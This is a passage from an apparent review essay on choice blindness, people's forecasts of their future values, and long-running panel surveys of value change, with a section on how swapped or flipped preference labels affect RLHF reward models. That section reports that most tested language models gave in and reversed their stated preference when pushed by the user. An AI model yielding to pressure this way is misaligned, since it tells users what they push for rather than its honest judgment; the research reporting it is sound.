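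They let 52% of the false answers stand in the first experiment and 50% in the second. The shifts towards the false answer, in points on the 100-point scale, can be worked out from the regression results:

| Comparison | Minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: all swapped answers against untouched ones | 12.8 | 4.6 |
| Experiment 2: all swapped answers against untouched ones | 12.1 | 7.3 |
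| Experiment 1: accepted swaps against corrected ones | 21.6 | 13.3 |
| Experiment 2: accepted swaps against corrected ones | 20.9 | 13.8 |

Strandberg and colleagues emphasise the comparison between accepted and corrected swaps, which gives the larger numbers. But participants decided which swaps to accept, and they tended to accept them where they had been less confident in their original answers (in the first experiment, average confidence was 56 out of 100 for accepted swaps and 70 for corrected ones). Those views might have drifted anyway. Comparing swapped with untouched answers is safer because the tablet chose at random which answers to swap. This comparison understates the effect of an accepted swap, since about half the swaps were corrected. If corrected swaps had no effect, the shift per accepted swap after a week is 4.6 / 0.52, or about 9 points, in the first experiment and 7.3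 / 0.50, or about 15, in the second. So the effect was real and still present after a week, but it was much smaller than the swap itself, which had moved a typical answer by about 50 points.

A week later, 41% of the altered answers that participants had accepted in the first experiment, and 47% in the second, were still on the opposite side of the midpoint from where they started, compared with 12% and 17% of the unaltered answers. The participants who switched sides probably did not feel that they had changed their minds, since they thought the new position was the one they had stated all along.

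These experiments followed people for at most a week. Other evidence on how long such shifts last is mixed. Strandberg and colleagues cite a study in which swapping faces affected people's preferences, but the effect was gone after a week. Tali Sharot and colleagues used a different method, leading people to believe they had subliminally chosen between holiday destinations, and found an effect two to three years later.

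The experiments support the idea that arguing for a false answer moves people further towards it, but less firmly than the paper's abstract suggests. The idea is plausible and fits the older finding that people persuade themselves by arguing a case. Among accepted swaps, people who had explained the false answer shifted about 10 points more than people who had only read it out. But explaining also made people somewhat more likely to correct a swap (53% against 44% in the first experiment, 56% against 46% in the second), so the swaps they accepted may have been on questions where their views were weaker. Across all swaps, where this problem does not arise, the two groups differed by only about 3 points, which could easily be chance. People who talked for longer about an accepted answer also did not move further towards it.

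The false records about gun control had no such effect. But those students only had to confirm a record, while all of Strandberg's participants had to state the false position aloud, including those who gave no reasons for it.

### Politeness, weak views and covert detection

People who don't mention the swap are probably not just being polite. Hall and colleagues guarded against politeness in the moral survey by telling participants that the researchers had no agenda and would not judge anyone's opinions. A participant who disliked an answer could also blame a slip of the pen. The final interview question described the trick outright, which invited people to claim they had noticed even if they hadn't. In the experiment with photographs, 84% of those who had missed every swap said they would certainly have spotted one if somebody had tried it, which someone who was only being polite would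 have little reason to say. They then showed surprise, and sometimes disbelief, when they learned the truth.

People also object readily in at least one related situation. *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024) found that people rejected a face they had wanted, with very high confidence, when they had reached it by the wrong movement. If people were merely reluctant to complain, they should have kept quiet here too.

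The presence of an experimenter may still matter. *Magic on the Menu*, a review of magic with food and drink, describes the original effect as stronger with an experimenter than on a screen. Politeness could explain this, but so could a skilled conjuror being better than a computer at directing attention. The ratings a week later are harder to explain by politeness, because somebody who knew that the tablet was wrong and said nothing to avoid a fuss would have had no obvious reason to move towards its answer on a fresh sheet of paper.

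A better objection is that people's initial preferences were weak, which clearly explains part of the result. In both the moral survey and Strandberg's experiments, people were more likely to correct a swap when their original answer was extreme. But weak preferences can't explain all of it, because even when participants in the moral survey had circled 1 or 9, so that the reversal switched them between total agreement and total disagreement, nearly a third of the reversals went unnoticed. Voters who called themselves politically engaged or certain of their views corrected no more swaps than the rest. In Strandberg's second experiment, the better predictor was a three-question test of whether people habitually check their first, intuitive answer.

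People can have a real attitude and still fail to notice when their answer is reversed. Hall and colleagues argue that otherwise half the Swedish population would have no attitudes on the most prominent moral issues of the day, but that makes the conclusion unwelcome rather than false. Strandberg's study provides stronger evidence. After a week, well over 80% of the answers that had not been altered were on the same side as before, so people were not making up their answers afresh each time. The same opinion can be steady as long as nobody interferes with it and easy to reverse when somebody does. A long record of stable answers is therefore little help in predicting how a person's values would change under an influence she has not yet met.

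A third possibility is that people detect the swap without being fully aware of it. In the Argentine study, participants were less confident in swapped answers than in real ones, even when they had not objected to the swap. This may be partly because people tend to miss swaps that involve views they were already unsure of. But *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) also cites pupil measurements from 2025 that suggest some covert detection. If so, "unnoticed" is a matter of degree, and people might be able to say that something felt off if asked the right question.

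### Annotators who miss a swap

Wu's March 2026 preprint tests for choice blindness in the kind of judgment used to train language models. Fifty paid workers, recruited through the website Prolific, each compared twenty pairs of AI answers from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of such comparisons. For ten of the pairs, they then had to justify their choice in writing on a page that showed only one answer, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." For four of those ten, the page showed the answer they had rejected.

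Of these 200 swaps, 91% went undetected. One worker had chosen an answer that used the planet Venus to explain why Lucifer is called the morning star. The page then showed a different answer, in which Lucifer was itself a planet, and the worker praised it as "specific and accurate".

But the 91% needs care. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the worker wrote outright that this was not the answer they had picked, and a worker might prefer not to raise problems with whoever was paying. What the justifications were about is more informative:

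| Content of the justification | Number of swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Says that the answer shown is the wrong one | 18 | 9% |
| Fits the answer originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Fits the swapped answer | 42 | 21% |
| Too vague to tell ("Good response. I like it") | 71 | 35.5% |

Only the 42 justifications in the third row clearly defend a choice the worker did not make. Wu reads the 69 in the second row as a sign that workers implicitly detected the swap. A more mundane explanation is that these workers already had their reason in mind when they clicked, and typed it without rereading the answer. Justifications that could be traced to one of the two answers matched the worker's real choice more often than the false one. Some workers who had raised no objection during the task described the swaps in a questionnaire at the end. Counting them, 40% of workers showed some awareness. Many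 of the justifications were also vague, which suggests that many of these people weren't paying close attention. That is a problem for RLHF, but a different one from having no stable preferences.

Engineers might replace the human annotators with language models. Wu tried the same thing on fifteen models, telling each one, without pressure, that it had preferred the other answer. Nine rejected almost every false statement, and the other six accepted between 4% and 33%. When the models' first replies gave no reasons for their choice, one model's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. But the rise was statistically significant in only four of the fifteen, and six still rejected nearly every false statement. Pressure was far more effective than false statements about the earlier choice. When Wu told the models that the other answer was much better and that they should reconsider, the median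 model gave in 91% of the time.

### Reward models trained on flipped labels

Wu then tested how much harm wrong labels would do. He flipped a random share of the 160,800 training comparisons in HH-RLHF, so that the rejected answer counted as the preferred one, and trained reward models on the result. The two models were small by current standards, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

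He measured each model's accuracy and margin on comparisons he had not altered. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model scores the answer people preferred higher. The margin is how much higher the preferred answer scores, on average. The margin halved with about 16% of labels flipped for the smaller model and about 33% for the larger. Accuracy barely changed at first. For the smaller model, it dropped by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped, 2.5 with 20% and 4.5 with 30%, before falling to chance at 50%.

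The Bradley–Terry model predicts roughly this. Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B 73% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of one point for A. If a quarter of the labels are flipped at random, the share recorded for A falls to 0.75 × 0.73 + 0.25 × 0.27, or about 62%, which corresponds to a lead of 0.47 points. The lead has roughly halved, but A is still ahead, and accuracy depends only on which answer is ahead. The labels carry no information only when half of them are flipped.

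A smaller margin therefore doesn't prove that a model is worse, since halving every score would leave the ranking of answers unchanged. It can still do harm, because engineers usually penalise a language model for moving far from its starting point, and that penalty more easily outweighs a weaker reward. Wu also has more direct evidence of damage. With 10% of labels flipped, the smaller model ranked 11% of test pairs differently from its clean counterpart, and with 30% flipped, it ranked 20% differently. Some of this difference would probably arise between any two training runs. Wu also used the corrupted models to pick the best of up to 64 answers. Scored by a clean reward model, their picks showed less improvement as corruption rose, and none at 50%. The corrupted models' own scores kept rising as they had more answers to choose from, as must happen when one takes the highest of more numbers,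 so an engineer who watched only those scores would see nothing wrong.

Errors do more damage when they are concentrated on close choices. When Wu flipped the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, it nearly destroyed the signal, while flipping the 30% with the largest margins left most of it intact. This matters because people miss swaps more often when their preference is weak. But Wu flipped all of the closest pairs, which teaches the model the reverse of what people said about them, whereas real mistakes would flip only some.

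The evidence does not link the annotators to the flipped labels. Wu's software recorded each worker's click before it showed the swapped answer, so all 200 recorded choices were the ones the workers had made. The experiment shows that annotators would miss most errors introduced between their click and the record, but it gives no reason to think such errors are common. If a software fault stored the wrong answer for 1% of clicks, and annotators who saw the stored answer missed 91% of the errors, 0.91% of labels would be wrong. To reach the 16% that halved the smaller model's margin, the software would have to store about 18% of clicks wrongly.

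Wu plays down covert detection, in which an annotator notices but stays silent, because it leaves the same corrupted label as not noticing. That argument holds only if the label is corrupted, which it was not in his experiment. He does mention a large fault in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, where a scoring error picked the wrong preferred answer in nearly half of all examples. People found the error only months later, by checking by hand. This is a good reason to audit datasets, but it is hardly evidence about the human mind.

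Wu also claims, more broadly, that annotators construct their preferences as they answer, so even a correctly stored click may reflect the page layout or question order. He may well be right. The direct test would be to give the same people the same pairs twice without swapping their choices, which Wu lists as future work. His workers agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, but that is disagreement between people, each of whom might answer the same way every time. Studies that repeat moral questions across sessions find that individuals change some of their answers, and these studies are much better evidence on this point than a swap made after the choice.

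The swap is closer to real life when an assistant keeps a profile of its user. Suppose the assistant wrongly infers from Ruth's questions about burglary that she supports the cameras, and asks her to confirm it. Strandberg's participants could see the false answer and press a button to change it. If Ruth behaved like them, there would be about an even chance that she let the error stand, and her view might then shift towards it. If the assistant instead asked her what she thinks of the cameras and compared her answer with the profile, it would expose the error without first suggesting an answer.

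## Forecasts of one's own future values

People may fail to foresee how their values will change over the coming years. *The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013), the best-known research on the subject, argues that people of every age believe they have changed a lot but will change little from now on. The research collected people's forecasts but did not measure the same people again later.

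### Forecasts set against older people's memories

Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson recruited most of their participants through the website of a French television programme about happiness. In their study of values, 2,717 adults aged 18 to 68 rated how important each of Schwartz's ten values was to them. Some then rated the values as they would have ten years earlier, and others as they expected to in ten years. The researchers calculated the difference between each person's two sets of ratings, ignoring whether the ratings rose or fell.

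The researchers compared people's forecasts with the recollections of people ten years older. For example, 18-year-olds predicted how much they would change by 28, and 28-year-olds reported how much they had changed since 18. Both groups were describing the same decade of life, so the comparison accounts for people changing less as they get older.

The forecasters expected much less change in their values than the older group recalled. The standardised regression coefficient was 0.46, a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations between the groups. For personality, the coefficient was 0.14, or about 0.3 standard deviations. The gap in values narrowed with age but remained among people over fifty.

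The forecasters may have expected too little change, the older group may have remembered too much, or the two generations may really differ. To find out, Quoidbach and colleagues used the survey Midlife in the United States (MIDUS), which had measured the personalities of 3,808 adults twice, about ten years apart. Because the two projects used different questionnaires, the researchers compared intraclass correlations, which equal 1 when two sets of ratings match exactly and fall as the ratings diverge. The correlation was 0.52 between the two MIDUS measurements, 0.51 between present and recalled personality, and 0.65 between present and predicted personality. They concluded that people recall roughly the right amount of change and predict too little.

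This check covered personality but not values. The researchers had no measurements of how much people's values change over ten years, so exaggerated memories could explain some or all of the gap in values.

Another study asked 7,130 people about preferences that are easy to remember, such as their favourite music and the name of their best friend. Again, people recalled more change than they predicted. But someone who thinks there is a 40% chance of having a different best friend in ten years should answer "the same" if she has to pick one. If everybody reasoned this way, nobody would predict a change and 40% would experience one, even though everyone had judged the odds correctly. Participants had answered on a four-point scale from "certainly the same" to "certainly different", which the researchers reduced to two categories. On the original scale, the standardised difference between recalled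 and predicted change was 0.06 instead of 0.19.

The same problem affects forecasts of values. At thirty, Ruth might be sure that her values will change but not know which ones will rise. Her best guess for each is then its present rating. Quoidbach and colleagues tried to rule this out by asking 1,163 people how much they had "changed as a person" over the last ten years and how much they would change over the next ten. The asymmetry remained. This answers the objection well, but the forecasts can't be checked, because nobody knows how much measured change corresponds to a given answer.

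In the last study, 170 people said how much they would pay for a concert ticket. Those who named their current favourite band would pay an average of $129 today to see it in ten years. Those who named their favourite band of ten years ago would pay $80 to see it in the coming week. Quoidbach and colleagues infer that people overpay because they think their tastes will last. But the prices were hypothetical, and a buyer who expected tickets to rise by about 5% a year could justify the difference. Buyers also had reasons to pay less for the later concert, since their money would earn no interest in the meantime and the band might split up. The result is suggestive, but it concerns musical taste, which probably changes more easily than values do.

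### How error can look like change

Even for personality, the comparison with MIDUS has a problem, because random error can count as change. Suppose a person doesn't change at all, but her mood and other accidents add a random error with a standard deviation of *s* each time she fills in a questionnaire. The difference between two of her scores has a standard deviation of √(*s*² + *s*²), or about 1.41*s*. Rises and falls cancel out on average if the researcher keeps their signs, but if the researcher ignores the signs, every difference counts as change. If the errors are normally distributed, the average size of the difference is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation, so the average apparent change is 0.80 × 1.41*s*, or about 1.13*s*.

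This affects forecasts much less. People rate their present and future selves in one sitting, so a good mood will probably raise both ratings and have little effect on the difference between them. Someone who correctly expects to stay the same can give the same rating twice, predicting no change. If she is measured again ten years later, she will appear to have changed by 1.13*s* on average, and to have underestimated how much she would change.

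Measurement error also lowers the correlation between two measurements. If a fifth of the variance in the MIDUS scores was error, removing it would raise the correlation from 0.52 to 0.52 / 0.80 = 0.65, the same as the figure for the forecasts. People would then have predicted about the right amount of change and remembered too much. The correlations for forecasts and recollections contain some error too, so this calculation doesn't prove that the forecasts were accurate, but it shows that a realistic amount of error could reverse the conclusion. This error doesn't explain the original gap between forecasts and recollections, since participants made both kinds of comparison in a single sitting.

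### The dispute over life satisfaction

MIDUS also asked people to rate their lives from 0 (the worst possible) to 10 (the best possible) now, ten years ago and ten years ahead. It repeated the questions about nine years later, so researchers can compare each person's forecast with their later rating. Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?*, made this comparison for 2,390 adults with an average age of 55. They found that 37.7% had predicted the right amount of change, 26.4% too much and 35.9% too little, and concluded that the illusion did not describe most people.

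In *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020) reached the opposite conclusion from the same survey. They argued that Harris and Busseri had analysed mean-level change, and compared this to tracking the average height of a building's lifts, which stays steady while each lift goes up and down. They instead measured how much each individual's satisfaction changed, regardless of direction, and found more change than people had predicted.

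In their reply, Busseri and Harris (2020), in *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'*, pointed out that they had analysed individuals as well as averages. The real difference, they said, was whether to count the direction of change. The same 2,390 people give both answers:

| Average change on the 0–10 scale | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping rises and falls apart | +0.22 | −0.04 |
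| Ignoring direction | 0.82 | 0.97 |

People expected their lives to improve, but on average their lives stayed about the same. Participants in their thirties to fifties expected too much improvement, those in their sixties were about right, and those in their seventies expected too much decline.

Neither side summarizes the individual results quite fairly. Harris and Busseri are right that most people did not predict too little change, but among those who got the amount wrong, predicting too little was more common than predicting too much. Only 31.6% of participants correctly predicted their later rating. Another 6.1% were counted as accurate because they predicted the right amount of change, but they got the direction wrong, for example by predicting a one-point rise when their rating fell by one point.

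The gap between 0.82 and 0.97 could easily be measurement error. The standard deviations and correlations that Harris and Busseri report imply a standard deviation of about 1.37 points for predicted changes and 1.46 for measured ones. To explain the difference, error would have to add 1.46² − 1.37², or about 0.26, to the variance of measured change. Measured change contains the error of two ratings, so if *s* is the standard deviation of the error in each, 2*s*² = 0.26 and *s* is about 0.36 points. Error of that size would make up only about 6% of the variance in people's ratings, and a single question about one's whole life probably has at least that much. But random error cannot explain the excess of expected improvement, because it raises as many ratings as it lowers.

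In the same table of correlations, people's later satisfaction correlated 0.52 with their earlier rating of their life at the time, but only 0.36 with their forecast. The earlier rating alone accounts for 27.0% of the variation in later satisfaction, and adding the forecast raises this to 27.4%. After allowing for age, the forecast adds slightly more, but still less than one percentage point. An observer who knew how satisfied Ruth was now would therefore learn almost nothing more about her future satisfaction by asking her to predict it.

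Satisfaction is not a value, though, and people may forecast it differently from how they forecast their values. Someone who wants a better life has a reason to expect to be more satisfied later, but no similar reason to expect to value security more.

### Forecasts, measurements and memories from the same people

*A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change* (Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky, 2017) compared students' forecasts of their values with later measurements. It followed 155 American college students for a year and 203 graduating students for four months. At the start, participants rated themselves on personality and Schwartz's ten values, and predicted their final ratings. At the end, they rated themselves again and tried to recall their first ratings. The graduating students also answered ten factual questions each time and estimated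 their past, present and future scores.

When the direction of change is ignored, participants predicted less change than they later recalled, and recalled less than the researchers measured. Averaged across all measures, forecasts were 0.72 standard deviations below measured change, and recollections were 0.51 below it. Forecasts were only 0.18 below recollections. The pattern held for values in both groups.

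People did not seem to underestimate change on one measure, a ten-item personality questionnaire. This exception fits the explanation that measurement error makes people appear to change more than they do, because the ten-item test is less noisy than a five-item version. When other people took the tests twice within two weeks, their scores correlated 0.923 on the ten-item version and 0.795 on the five-item version. If the mismatch is all error, a person who never changed would appear to change by about 0.31 standard deviations on the longer test and 0.51 on the shorter one. Molouki and colleagues note the discrepancy and call for more research on it, but do not offer this explanation.

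The factual questions have the same problem, even though their answers are objectively right or wrong. If a student always has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly, her scores on two ten-question tests will differ by about 1.8 points on average, even if she hasn't learned or forgotten anything.

The results are more convincing when the analysis includes the direction of change. In the first group, participants expected their personality ratings to improve by an average of about 5.7 points on a 100-point scale over the year, but the ratings rose by only about 0.3. About half the participants improved and half declined, by similar amounts. Those who declined had made much larger forecasting errors than those who improved (15.9 points against 5.3), and Molouki and colleagues conclude that people specifically neglect the possibility of getting worse. But this difference in errors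 is almost automatic when nearly everyone expects a modest improvement and the measured changes scatter evenly around zero. It is safer to conclude that participants were too optimistic in general.

Molouki and colleagues counted a rise in any value except conformity as an improvement, because a separate group of people had said they would be pleased to see it. But the idea of improvement fits values poorly, because values are priorities and people cannot give more priority to all of them.

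In *Perceptions of values over time and why they matter*, Foad, Maio and Hanel (2020) asked 934 people in four studies to rate their past, present and future values. Participants under 35 generally expected both self-enhancement (power and success) and self-transcendence (care for others) to become more important to them. They seem to have ignored that one usually falls as the other rises. Older participants expected to care more about others and less about power and success. Participants generally reported larger differences between their past and present values than between their present and future ones. The studies show that people expect their values to change, but Foad and colleagues did not measure anyone's values again later to check whether these forecasts were accurate.

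### Why people report so much past change

These findings are compatible with the experiments on spanking and bussing, in which people remembered their earlier views as too close to their present ones. People here readily say that they have changed, but they can recall more change than they predict and still recall less than occurred. Molouki and colleagues found this pattern, although error inflates the measured change.

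People are also likely to assume different things about themselves in the two cases. On Ross's theory, people work out what they were like in the past from what they are like now and an assumption about whether such things change. Few students would expect their view of spanking to shift within ten weeks, but nearly everyone thinks that ten years changes a person. Reconstructing the past this way could therefore hide a change over ten weeks and exaggerate one over ten years.

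Participants in the MIDUS surveys exaggerated how much their life satisfaction had improved. At the second survey, they rated their present lives at 7.98 on average and their lives ten years earlier at 7.45. Their average rating nine years earlier had been 7.91. They reported an improvement of 0.53 points, but their ratings had risen by only 0.07. Their recollections also correlated slightly less with their earlier ratings (0.39) than with their present ones (0.42).

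More recent studies suggest that this happens mostly to people who are happy now. Prati and Senik (2022) compared recalled and measured satisfaction in surveys of more than 60,000 people, and concluded that feeling happy today seems to imply feeling better than yesterday. *Happier Than Ever*, a conference poster by Hong, Choi and Jung (2026), reports four studies of 1,353 people in all, in which people remembered being less satisfied in the past than they were now. Happier people did this more, even after accounting for how much their satisfaction had actually changed. Hong and colleagues suggest that people rebuild the past to see themselves as improving. If so, Quoidbach's older participants may have exaggerated how much their values had changed, although none of these studies measured how people remembered their values.

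Measured change is not always more accurate than the change people report. Kaiser and Prati (2025), in *Why you should measure subjective changes*, found that people's direct answers about how their satisfaction had changed were more sensitive to life events than the difference between ratings given at different times, and tracked changes in objective benefits more accurately. If the same is true of values, asking Ruth whether security matters more to her than it used to could reveal something that comparing her old and new ratings misses.

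### British, Chinese, American and Japanese answers

Most of the early evidence came from Europe and North America. Guo and Spina (2019), in *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change*, compared students in Britain and in Macau, China. Each student rated ten values as they were now and as they had been ten years ago or would be in ten years' time. The average changes, in points on a nine-point scale, were:

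| Group | Recalled change | Expected change |
|---|---|---|
| British students | 1.61 | 1.09 |
| Chinese students | 1.18 | 1.10 |

The two groups' forecasts were almost identical. Only the British students showed the asymmetry, because they recalled more past change than the Chinese students did. Guo and Spina attribute this to how distant the past feels. Chinese students felt closer to their past selves, and people tend to assume that less change happens in a shorter time.

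The British students' answers may be accurate. They were 22 on average, so most had been children ten years earlier and could reasonably think they had changed more since then than they would by their early thirties. *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits* (2022) makes a similar point about adults aged 18 to 40, who thought they had become more open and extraverted but expected no further rise. These traits do develop roughly that way with age. But age cannot explain the difference between the two countries, since the Chinese students were even younger and recalled less change.

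*Cultural Differences in Susceptibility to the End of History Illusion* (Haas and Omura, 2021) compared nearly 5,000 adults using the American MIDUS survey and its Japanese counterpart. For life satisfaction, recalled change exceeded predicted change by 0.34 points in the United States and 0.16 in Japan. So the asymmetry also occurs outside the West, though it is smaller in Japan. Here too, the two countries differed clearly in how people viewed the past.

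Haas and Omura define the illusion as recalling more past change than one predicts for the future. But a change is unforeseen only when people predict less change than will occur, which this definition doesn't require. A group could show the illusion because its members exaggerate how much they changed in the past, even if their forecasts are accurate. Other groups, such as the Chinese students, could lack the illusion and still be wrong about the future.

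### Projection bias

Quoidbach and colleagues offer two reasons people might expect too little change. People like to think that their present values are admirable and that they know themselves well, so they dislike the idea of changing. They may also find it hard to imagine how they will change, and take this as a sign that they won't.

A third possibility is that people underestimate change in everybody, at least in personality. In *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026) asked 887 Americans how much various characteristics change between the ages of 15 and 90. They rated personality traits as changing less than nearly all the others. Yet in eight long-running surveys covering 166,971 people, average changes in personality were as large as changes in life satisfaction, income and self-esteem, and often larger. Random error would not have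 inflated these averages, because increases and decreases could offset each other. This is good evidence that people underestimate how much personality changes in general, but the study did not test forecasts of one's own future or cover values.

Economists have a model of the tendency that doesn't depend on its psychological cause. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, describe what Molouki and colleagues summarise as overestimating how far one's present preferences will persist. In its simplest form, a person's prediction of how much she will value something is a weighted average:

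predicted future value = (1 − α) × actual future value + α × present value

A person with an α of 0 predicts her future tastes perfectly, and one with an α of 1 assumes they will never change. Suppose Ruth at thirty gives street cameras a value of 2 out of 10 and at fifty will give them 8. With an α of 0.5, she predicts 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 2 = 5. She foresees the direction of the change but only half its size. The concert prices fit this model, since people who expect their musical taste to last will pay too much for a concert far in the future.

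The model fits the forecasts of satisfaction and personality less well. A person with projection bias expects too small a change, but these participants expected an improvement that on average hardly happened, and no value of α between 0 and 1 can produce that pattern. An AI assistant planning around Ruth's later values should assume a larger change than she predicts, in the same direction, if she has projection bias, but a smaller one if she is predicting the person she hopes to become.

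## How values move with age in long-running surveys

To check a forecast of Ruth's values at fifty, whether her own or an observer's, researchers have to measure her values at both thirty and fifty. A few surveys in Germany and the Netherlands have come close to this by measuring the values of thousands of people repeatedly for up to 26 years.

### Age, generation and period

A cheaper method is to survey people of all ages once, but a single survey can't separate the effect of ageing from the effect of generation. If fifty-year-olds in a 2008 survey valued security more than thirty-year-olds did, they may have valued it just as much when they were thirty.

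When researchers follow the same people over time, differences in birth year can't explain changes in those people's values. Ageing isn't necessarily the cause either, because events that happen as people age can affect everyone at once. Researchers call this a period effect. For example, Bardi and colleagues cite a study in which security became more important to Finns after the attacks of 11 September 2001, then later returned to its earlier level of importance.

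Some algebra shows why the three are hard to separate. Suppose a person's rating of security rises by *a* points for each year of age, people born a year later rate it *c* points higher, and each calendar year adds *p* points to everyone's rating. In a single survey, fifty-year-olds will score 20 × (*a* − *c*) points more than thirty-year-olds. One person's rating will rise by 20 × (*a* + *p*) points between thirty and fifty. If both differences are 0.4 points, ageing could explain everything, with *a* = 0.02 and the others zero, but *a* could also be zero, with *c* = −0.02 and *p* = 0.02. Each generation would then care less about security than the one before, while events raised everyone's rating. Comparing thirty-year-olds in different years doesn't help, because that difference depends on *c* + *p*, which is zero in both cases. Researchers have to assume something about one of the three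 to estimate the others.

The two methods can show change in opposite directions. Smallenbroek and Stanciu (2024), in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, describe a three-year survey in New Zealand in which older people rated conservation higher than younger people did, but individuals became less conservative over time. Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, cite what appears to be the same survey as evidence that conservation rises, possibly because they mistook the difference between age groups for change within individuals.

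### Germans from their twenties to their forties

Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023) analysed two German panels in *Are values stable throughout adulthood*. One followed 242 highly educated activists and sympathisers of the peace movement from 1999 to 2017, when their average age rose from 28 to 46. The other was a representative household survey, from which they used 7,833 people born between 1966 and 1978, whose average age was 21 in 1990 and 45 in 2016. The abstract gives the sample sizes as 1,209 and 19,566, but the larger figure counts completed questionnaires rather than people, and the smaller one seems to as well.

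| Higher-order value | Peace activists (nine-point scale) | General population (four-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Conservation | +0.49 | +0.36 to +0.40 |
| Openness to change | −0.18 after ten years, then back to the starting level | −0.43 |
| Self-enhancement | −0.20 | −0.23 to −0.35 |
| Self-transcendence | +0.22 | +0.15 |

Where the table gives a range, people with and without tertiary education changed by different amounts. The activists' conservation rose by about 0.4 standard deviations, and their other values changed by less than 0.2. In the general population, the changes were roughly 0.3 to 0.7 standard deviations, perhaps because the people surveyed were in their early twenties. The paper's starting levels for the general population are inconsistent (self-transcendence is the highest of the four values in one place and the lowest in another), so the changes are safer to use than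 the levels.

In the general population, values changed most between the mid-twenties and the mid-thirties, and most of them had levelled off by the forties. Openness stopped falling at about forty, and by 2016 conservation had begun to decline. Self-enhancement was still falling at that point among people with tertiary education. The activists' values, apart from openness, kept changing at a steady rate up to the age of 46.

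The rise in conservation in the general population is weak evidence about whether Ruth will come to favour street cameras. The survey measured conservation by asking how important a happy partnership and having children were, so the rise may mainly show that people start wanting families in their late twenties. The activists rated social order, politeness and respect for tradition, which are much closer to what Schwartz means by conservation. The rise among the activists is therefore better evidence, though they were volunteers who stayed in a study of the nuclear threat for decades.

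Only 22% of the people in the household survey answered across the whole period. Most of the rest answered either before 2009 or from 2010 onwards, so the average path from age 21 to 45 is partly based on different people at different ages. Because everyone in both panels was born at around the same time, the effects of age and historical period are almost impossible to separate. These Germans were in their thirties and early forties during the 2008 financial crisis, and Smallenbroek and colleagues suggest that economic insecurity may have contributed to the fall in openness.

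### Two analyses of one Dutch panel

A Dutch internet panel, which began in 2008 with a random sample of households, covers a much wider range of ages. Leijen and colleagues used the answers of 1,599 people, aged 16 to 84 at the start, who completed all seven surveys of values up to 2020. They subtracted each person's average rating from that person's rating of each value, a method psychologists call ipsatising, so that the scores reflect priorities rather than a habit of giving high or low ratings.

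The table shows the twelve-year changes, in points, implied by their yearly rates for women without higher education. The rates for men and for people with higher education differ slightly.

| Value | Born 1925–45 | Born 1946–64 | Born 1965–79 | Born 1980–92 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security (conservation) | +0.04 | +0.18 | +0.17 | +0.36 |
| Stimulation (openness) | +0.10 | −0.17 | −0.30 | −0.55 |
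| Self-direction (openness) | −0.06 | +0.05 | +0.11 | +0.20 |
| Power (self-enhancement) | +0.08 | −0.10 | −0.20 | −0.43 |
| Universalism (self-transcendence) | −0.01 | +0.06 | +0.12 | +0.20 |
| Benevolence (self-transcendence) | −0.06 | −0.02 | +0.01 | +0.14 |

Conformity, achievement and hedonism did not change significantly in any generation. The other values changed most in the youngest group, who aged from 16–28 to 28–40 during the study, and hardly at all in the oldest. This fits the German finding that change slows at around forty. A period effect that moved all four generations equally can't explain these results, though events may still have affected the young more.

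Hedonism differed a good deal between generations. In 2008, the youngest generation scored about half a point higher than the oldest. But each generation's score stayed level for twelve years, so Leijen and colleagues conclude that the difference reflects when people were born rather than how old they are. That is the simplest explanation, although the effects of ageing and events could have cancelled each other out.

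Smallenbroek and Stanciu analysed the same panel but included everyone aged 25 to 70 who had answered fully at least once, a total of 10,860 people. They left out 2020 because of the pandemic and allowed for unemployment and economic growth. Universalism rose by 0.021 standard deviations a year, or 0.23 over eleven years. Stimulation and achievement each fell by 0.015 a year, or about 0.17 in total, and hedonism rose by about 0.09 over the period. The falls in stimulation and achievement shrank with age and disappeared among older people. Benevolence and conformity rose in younger adults but declined in older ones, so their averages barely changed.

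The two analyses mostly agree on how individuals changed but disagree on why age groups differ. Leijen and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to generation, and Smallenbroek and Stanciu mainly to age. Both used largely the same survey answers, so the disagreement comes from their models. Leijen and colleagues compared four generations and measured age only within each one, so their model attributes most of the difference between old and young to generation. Smallenbroek and Stanciu included age directly, alongside ten narrower birth groups. They acknowledge that the effects of age, generation and period can't all be separated. The similar results on individual change increase confidence in the statistics, but they are not a replication in a second set of people.

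The German and Dutch studies agree best on self-transcendence, which generally rises, and self-enhancement, which generally falls. The Dutch studies seem to disagree about achievement, a component of self-enhancement, partly because they label the same value differently. The 2024 study counts the importance of "social recognition" towards achievement, while the 2022 study uses it as its only measure of power.

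The countries differ most in how openness changed. It fell in the German population, and fell and then recovered among the activists. In the Netherlands, the desire for an exciting life declined, but self-direction rose in the 2022 study and stayed the same in the 2024 study. The German and Dutch results may conflict less than they appear to, because Smallenbroek and colleagues found that both German questionnaires measured openness mostly through pleasure and excitement. The questionnaires therefore provide little evidence about whether people like Ruth come to value their independence less.

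The results for conservation also differ. It rose strongly in both German panels. In the Netherlands, security rose but conformity did not rise overall, and the 2024 study did not measure security. It is unclear how much of the difference comes from the people surveyed and how much from the questions they were asked.

### When one value rises, does its opposite fall?

In both German panels, conservation and self-transcendence rose while self-enhancement fell. Openness also fell in the general population. This is roughly what Schwartz's circle predicts, but these are average changes. Bardi and colleagues tested the prediction on individuals. Besides the high school students, they followed two groups of British university students, one for a year and one for three months, and 135 Australian adults for two years.

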